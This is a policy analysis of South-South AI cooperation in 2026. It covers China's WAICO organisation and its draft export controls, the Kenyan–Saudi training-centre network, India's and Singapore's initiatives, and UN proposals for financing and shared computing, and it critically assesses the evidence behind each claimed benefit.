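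WAICO is still being set up. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish it on 6 November 2026 (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and promised to get the organisation working, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

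### Who joined, and the link to the UN

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its membership overlaps only partly with the Group of 77. Caixin Global (2026) named Group members Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. Cuba, Laos and Tajikistan also signed, as did Oman, according to Ameerudheen's *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* (2026). Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan signed too, but are outside the Group.

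Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam. All but Georgia belong to the Group. This brought the total to 37, and by November Guo counted 38 founding members. Even if all 38 belonged to the Group, more than two-thirds of the bloc would still be outside WAICO.

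India is the most important country that has not joined. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in The Week, suggested security concerns and geopolitical alignments as possible reasons, and warned that India could lose influence over AI rules by staying out. India has its own AI industry and trains foreign officials itself, so it has less to gain from membership than Laos or Togo. It also has a long rivalry with China. South-South cooperation in AI therefore has at least two large providers that do not work together in this organisation.

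Caixin Global noted that WAICO operates outside the UN system. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the AI governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. He added that every nation needs a seat at the table. A body with 38 members can't provide that, but the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had met in Geneva ten days earlier, is open to all. Fu had said in May that China supports a central role for the UN. The two forums could sensibly divide the work, with the UN discussing principles and WAICO running projects, but governments with small foreign ministries may struggle to follow both.

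### Training, computing power and open models

China's most specific promise is to train people from developing countries. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on the state-run site China.org.cn, puts the figure at 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. That is 1,000 a year, several times the pace of the Group of Friends' workshops, but fewer than eight a year for each of the Group's more than 130 members. The promise is broad enough to cover a thousand engineers on year-long courses, which would make a real difference to some small countries, or a thousand officials at week-long seminars, which would not.

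China is also building AI application centres for members of ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian countries), the African Union, the Arab League and the BRICS group of large emerging economies. In September 2026 the Chinese research official Li Xiuquan described further exchanges under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure and investment programme, and a three-year capacity-building programme for ASEAN countries. Fu listed three AI plans and initiatives in May, and China announced another at the Shanghai conference in July. These plans overlap a good deal, so it will be difficult to tell which training places are new.

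China's offer of computing power is much vaguer. Xinhua's *China's AI solutions power development, improve safety across Global South* (2026) reports that the July action plan calls for "more inclusive intelligent computing services", but gives no quantity, price or location. The China.org.cn commentary claims that China's initiatives provide hardware as well as training, but does not identify any of the hardware. These announcements do not specify how many hours of chip time a government could expect from WAICO.

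Open models are the strongest part of the offer because they already exist. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers it learned in training, so a university can download the model, run it on its own machines and adapt it with local data, without asking the developer or paying for each query. Li said that Chinese teams were making leading models available to the world and that China had opened about 30,000 datasets to AI institutions and government agencies, according to allAfrica's *China Seeks Deeper AI Cooperation With Global South* (2026). The datasets' value to other countries depends on their languages and subjects, which Li did not specify.

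A laboratory in Nairobi or New Delhi can download these models whether or not its government has joined WAICO. WAICO could provide scarcer resources, such as computers to run the models and people who know how to adapt them.

### The shrimp ponds of Takeo

Chinese officials and state media also cite practical projects. In Takeo province in Cambodia, drones feed shrimp daily and a monitoring system sends water-quality data to operators, who adjust the ponds. The equipment came through the China–ASEAN Smart Farm Integrated Development Pilot Program. Xinhua reported that shrimp farmers there had "more than tripled their annual income per hectare" with the help of such technologies.

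This would be a remarkable result, but Xinhua did not give the income before or after, the number of farms or the period. It is also unclear whether "income" means sales or profit, which can differ greatly when margins are thin. Suppose a farmer sells shrimp worth $10,000 from a hectare and spends $8,000 on feed, young shrimp and power, leaving a profit of $2,000. If sales rise by 40 per cent to $14,000 and costs stay the same, profit triples to $6,000. Better feeding might produce this increase, but so might a 40 per cent rise in the price of shrimp, without any new technology.

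Researchers would need records from before the project started to credit the gain to it, and would need to compare the ponds with similar ones that did not get the equipment, over the same seasons. Ideally they would choose the first ponds by lottery, since the most capable farmers tend to join pilots first. They would have to subtract the full cost of the drones and sensors, including any part that China paid. Disease, the number of harvests a year and how densely farmers stock their ponds could also account for much of the change.

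Crediting the benefit to AI would require a further comparison with ponds that have the same sensors and drones but use feeding schedules people set by simple rules. Xinhua's description leaves some doubt about how much the AI does, since drones can follow a timetable without it and the operators at Takeo make the adjustments themselves. If most of the benefit comes from measuring oxygen in the water regularly, farmers elsewhere could get it with a cheap sensor.

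Xinhua's other examples vary in how far they count as cooperation. The China Meteorological Administration's early-warning system, MAZU, operates in Pakistan, Ethiopia, Mongolia and Djibouti. Here a public agency is sharing something that other governments need. South Africa's railway authority uses a monitoring system from Huawei, which looks like an ordinary purchase. In Brazil, a Chinese state company has installed its own AI model at its power-grid subsidiary. This may well make the grid safer, but it is mostly a company using its own software.

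### Would Chinese supply replace one dependence with another?

On 3 July 2026, shortly before the Geneva meeting, two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, criticised the current AI industry in a joint statement. They treated American and Chinese corporations as parts of the same problem, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' summary, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*. Workers in the South prepare training data for low pay, and their countries supply minerals, land, energy and water. The coalitions argued that this arrangement leaves these countries with "deep dependencies" on infrastructure they do not control.

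The coalitions were writing about corporations in general, two weeks before the WAICO signing, but their argument also applies to Chinese aid if the aid leads to Chinese contracts. Even if China has no bad intentions, an engineer who trains on one company's tools tends to recommend them later, a ministry that stores its data in one company's cloud finds it expensive to leave, and a shrimp farmer needs spare parts for the drones.

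Two of the coalitions' five demands bear directly on China. One was for investment in global public computing power, which would let countries use machines that no single company owned. The other was to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. Under this principle, used in climate negotiations, all countries share a duty, but those with greater means or greater responsibility for the problem do more. China has long invoked the principle as a developing country, but because Chinese companies are among the leaders in AI, applying it there would put China among the countries expected to do the most.

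China replies that its models are open and its partnerships equal. Li said that developing countries should help shape the rules, not just receive technology passively. The China.org.cn commentary promises "mutual respect, shared prosperity, and joint governance", which it contrasts with Western export controls and closed technology clubs. It also praises China for "weaving a web of mutual dependence", even though dependence is the concern in this debate. Cambodia may come to depend on Chinese AI, but the dependence is unlikely to be mutual.

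Open models partly protect a country from losing access to AI. A supplier can cut off a cloud service overnight, but it can't take back a model that a university has already downloaded. The university still needs chips to run the model, however, and it could lose access to later versions because it relies on the developer for them. The field moves so fast that a model nobody updates can fall well behind within a year.

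### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, three months after the WAICO signing, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Preventing misuse is a legitimate aim, but American officials also cite security when they restrict chip exports, and the Group has criticised limits on technology flows in general.

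The draft mostly supports China's claim about open models. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, so the models universities use today would be unaffected. New open-source exports would still go through a simplified licensing procedure, which would give officials some say over what Chinese developers can share in future.

The rules on closed models are less reassuring. A Chinese company would face controls if it deployed a restricted model overseas, for example in a government data centre in Ethiopia. The controls would not cover foreigners who use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The Ethiopian government could therefore still use the model as a remote service, which leaves the supplier in control, but might need Beijing's permission to run it on its own machines. A country worried about dependence would prefer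 the reverse, but the restriction makes sense for China because a model on a foreign server is easier to steal or misuse.

The controls require companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). A Chinese supplier planning a project in another developing country must now check whether its technology is on the list.

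The final rules will also be an early sign of how much countries gain from joining WAICO. China could give fellow members automatic licences for civilian projects, or agree to explain any refusal. If it treats their applications like everyone else's, membership will have given them no firmer claim on Chinese technology than they had before.

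## AI projects led by Kenya, Saudi Arabia, India and other members

In September 2025, Kenya and Saudi Arabia asked other governments to link their AI training centres in one network. In February 2026, India published a collection of AI projects for other countries to copy. Singapore has agreed to work with UNDP to offer its AI literacy courses abroad. These governments mainly offer skills and knowledge. The UN report that invited governments to form a network of training centres also proposed a global fund for AI, but nobody appears to have publicly pledged money to it.

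### The Secretary-General's financing report

Governments used the Global Digital Compact, their 2024 agreement on digital policy, to ask UN Secretary-General António Guterres for financing ideas. He replied in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), which sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet, few usable datasets and hardly any experts. In tier 1 countries, universities or ministries have some basic computing equipment and are running early pilots. Tier 4 countries train their own large models.

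Guterres wanted every country to reach at least tier 1, which requires a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, plus a national AI strategy and some international cooperation. The strategy is the cheapest of these, but in 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had none. For the two lowest tiers, Guterres suggested a small amount of local computing power supplemented by cloud services. Private investors are unlikely to pay for this because the returns are too low, so the money would have to come from taxes, charity or aid.

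The main proposal is a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion in commitments and aim to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Guterres did not specify how many countries or the cost per country. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. An equal split would give each between $11 million and $33 million, which might cover a modest computing cluster and several years of courses, but not a large data centre.

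Big technology companies could fill the fund by donating between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, or $2 trillion at the higher rate. Guterres pointed to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But that charge works like a tax, whereas a technology company could stop donating at any time.

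Guterres also suggested bonds modelled on those that pay for vaccines. Donors sign binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against the pledges so that the money is available at once. This speeds up spending but still depends on donors. It also suits vaccines better than computers, since donors could still be paying for AI chips long after the chips were obsolete.

A third idea is for creditors to cancel debts if the debtor spends an equivalent amount on AI. This would appeal to the Group's many indebted members, but it only helps a government that was going to repay. If the creditor cancels a debt it never expected to collect, the government takes on a spending obligation without freeing up any cash.

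In early 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent, and the EU launched a €200 billion investment programme. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that in several cases nobody had clearly identified where the announced money would come from. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from recent announcements.

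The same warning now applies to the UN's own fund. Guterres set a target of $3 billion at the New Delhi summit (UN News, *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all*, 2026). In July he promised to present recommendations soon (Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). On 23 November, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as something he "has proposed". No government, company or foundation appears to have publicly pledged money to it, even though the Group asked governments in Geneva to put the voluntary options into practice. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the next Secretary-General will have to decide whether to keep asking for contributions.

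Even if the fund were fully financed, countries might still depend on the same few suppliers. Tech Policy Press' *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration but UN's vision entrenches it* argues that a country can build data centres through its own companies and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models. This is a fair objection to relying on the fund for independence, but a less convincing reason to withhold money from a country that has no computing hardware.

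### The Kenyan–Saudi network

In the report, Guterres invited governments to set up centres for "exchange and cooperation" and offer them to a UN-supported network. Kenya and Saudi Arabia took up the invitation on 23 September 2025 at a New York event they held with the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), a Saudi centre linked to UNESCO. Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* lists China, India, Kazakhstan and Trinidad among the governments that committed to exploring the idea. Cisco, Oracle and WorldQuant University promised to work with the network on training.

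Members signed the founding document, a cooperation framework, in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Global Dialogue opened. *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (Zong, 2026) puts the membership at 19 countries and nearly 30 centres and organisations. It names signatories from 12 countries: Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Viet Nam. Ten of these countries belong to the Group, and the African Union also signed.

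Other counts differ. Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) refers to 19 "countries and organizations", which could mean fewer than 19 countries. Later in July, Guterres said more than 20 countries had nominated centres. The counts probably differ partly because some include nominations and others only signatures. For example, Rwanda, Slovakia, South Africa, and Trinidad and Tobago had nominated institutions by February but are not among the signatories Zong names.

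Members trade services through "offer sheets", on which each centre lists what it can provide. A university in Guinea that wanted to teach its staff to prepare speech data could look for a centre offering such a course and ask for it. This fits the Group's principle that the recipient decides what it needs, and it requires very little administration. But centres can only choose from what others offer. If every member offers a course on AI ethics and none offers chips, a centre that needs chips cannot get them through the network.

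There is no sign of a common budget. Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT), Kenya's member institution, says the network relies on in-kind contributions from universities, governments, companies and development partners. Flights, teachers' time and electricity still cost money, so a poor university may be unable to accept a free course that requires sending people to another continent.

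JKUAT opened its AI centre in December 2025, three months after the New York event, so the plan for a network may have helped Kenya create the centre. Its head, Muliaro Wafula, told a Shanghai forum in July that members were applying their list of contributions first in places such as Kenya, where it was promoting data sharing. His remark, reported in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026), is the clearest sign so far that the network is operating. However, he made it less than two weeks after the launch, and the account does not identify any dataset or user.

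China has more influence than the network's Kenyan and Saudi origins suggest. According to Zong, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai led the planning of the interim secretariat and the drafting of the operating rules. But India is also a founding member, so the Group's two largest providers of training both belong to the network, which is not the case in WAICO. The network also has a member from a developed country, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Germany. HIIG's *AI capacity building* describes a network whose members pool expertise, computing capacity, datasets and models.

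### Training that Saudi Arabia and India already provide

The best figures on training come from Women Elevate, a Saudi programme older than the network, which aims to teach 25,000 women worldwide about AI in three years. Its online course takes 26 hours over five or six weeks and leads to a basic Microsoft certificate. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), Abdurrahman Habib, who leads the Saudi centre, told a session in February 2026 that about 29,000 women had registered in the first year and 6,000, from 86 countries, had completed the training.

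Habib also reported a completion rate of 89 per cent. This probably refers only to women who started the course, since 6,000 is about 21 per cent of the 29,000 who registered. Many of the others were probably waiting for a place or had lost interest. The rate would still be very high for a free online course. At 6,000 a year, the programme would reach 18,000 women in three years, so it has to speed up to meet its target.

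Kenya has adapted the course for its foreign ministry and trained more than 300 women there. One member of the Group is therefore using another's AI programme, which shows how easily another country can reuse a short course. The 26-hour course is only an introduction and will not prepare anyone to build or adapt a model. An American company issues the certificate, so the programme may steer students towards a Northern supplier even though its organisation is South-South.

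India's contribution is larger but less specific to AI. Amit Shukla, an official at India's foreign ministry, told the same session that India's Technical and Economic Cooperation programme offers about 10,000 fully funded, in-person places a year, in nearly 400 courses at 100 institutes. Shukla said that some of the courses were on AI and that India intended to expand them, but gave no number. If a tenth of the places were for AI, India would match the 1,000 a year that China has promised.

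### India's offers at the New Delhi summit

The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first summit in its global series to be held in a developing country. Its declaration, which 92 countries and international organisations endorsed, came with several voluntary initiatives. IAPP's *AI Impact Summit showcases global vision toward responsible AI* describes two that concern sharing between countries. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes affordable access to basic AI resources and supports innovation that suits local needs. The Global AI Impact Commons is a platform for copying and expanding successful uses of AI in other countries.

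Like the Group's own declarations, the Charter states a goal most governments already accept and does not oblige any of them to fund it. The Commons is more practical. It opened with over 80 descriptions of AI projects in more than 30 countries.

Reusing one of these projects would take a lot of work. Suppose officials in Malawi found a flood-warning system like the one in Laos. They would first have to ask its developers whether they could use the software, and under what licence. They would then need several years of readings from Malawi's own rivers, because a model trained on one river may be very inaccurate for another. Engineers would retrain the model on these readings and test it on past floods left out of the training data, counting missed floods and false alarms. It would make sense only after these tests to buy sensors and sirens, train villagers and find a budget for repairs.

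The Commons can help with the first step, finding the project, and perhaps with contacting its developers. It would help much more if each entry included the code, the licence, the running costs and an honest account of what went wrong. No government seems to have publicly reported running a project from the Commons in its own country, although nine months is a short time for a public agency to do so.

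Singh et al., in the Carnegie Endowment essay collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*, say the Commons may join a "growing catalogue of well-intentioned but underutilized multilateral initiatives". The risk is greater because the next summit is in Switzerland, and a new host has its own projects to promote. To address this, the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) proposes tying the summit's results to the UN's work, including the Global Dialogue. This would give the Commons a more permanent home, but probably not more money.

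India also offers its experience with digital public infrastructure, the shared systems that let people prove their identity, make payments and allow institutions to exchange data about them. These systems make some uses of AI much easier, though they are not AI themselves. For example, a ministry that wants to send farmers personal advice and a subsidy has to know who they are, obtain their land records and pay them. UNOSSC has noted that several governments with such systems are willing to share what they have learned, and Shukla suggested that India's work on combining them with AI could benefit the network. Neither named a recipient country or a budget. A country that copied an identity system would also need privacy laws and a way to serve people it fails to recognise.

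### Singapore's courses with UNDP

Singapore is one of the world's richest countries but belongs to the Group, so its help to other members counts as South-South cooperation. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, signed a memorandum of understanding with UNDP to offer AI education in six pilot countries in Southeast Asia, the Pacific and the Caribbean. The agreement builds on AI4Good, a programme that AI Singapore launched in Asia in 2024.

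The partners want to raise AI literacy, help teachers teach the subject, make learning more inclusive, promote ethical use and strengthen the institutions that will keep the courses running. They hope that people from marginalised groups will use AI to look for jobs or start businesses. The work with teachers and institutions is probably the most valuable, because a trained teacher can reach a new class every year after the foreign partner has left.

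AI Singapore announced the agreement without naming the six countries or giving a budget, timetable or target number of trainees. The memorandum alone is not evidence that anyone has taken a course, and without a target, later enrolment figures would be hard to judge. The partners also acknowledged that around one in three people worldwide are offline. Online lessons would not reach them, and classroom teaching costs more.

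### Computing power

There is no documented case of one developing country using another's computers for AI work under these projects. The network's members intend to cooperate on shared computing capacity, but they have not published how much chip time they offer or to whom. Governments may have made private or bilateral arrangements outside these projects.

India is an obvious candidate to be the first member to share computing power. Its national AI mission has 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. But India created the mission for its own researchers and companies, so it may have little to spare. Singh et al. point out that India's plans for more data centres already face limits on water, energy and grid capacity.

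Sean Seow, a speaker at the session that Digital Watch covered, drew attention to two further obstacles, latency (the delay while data travels to a distant machine and back) and laws that require data to stay in the country. Latency hardly matters for a university that sends off a training job and collects the result two days later, but it can make a voice assistant respond too slowly. Data laws may rule out sending hospital records abroad but seldom prevent work on public weather data. Governments could therefore start with research on public data. Seow also suggested that countries combine their demand to negotiate lower prices, which they could do without owning any machines.

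At a summit on AI safety that Barbados, a member of the Group, hosted with the UN on 23 November 2026, participants made the latest proposal. They called for governments, businesses and philanthropies to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This is more specific than UNOSSC's brief mention of shared infrastructure in April because it identifies who should contribute and what they should provide. The next step would be for a government to offer a site and for a funder to pay for the GPUs.
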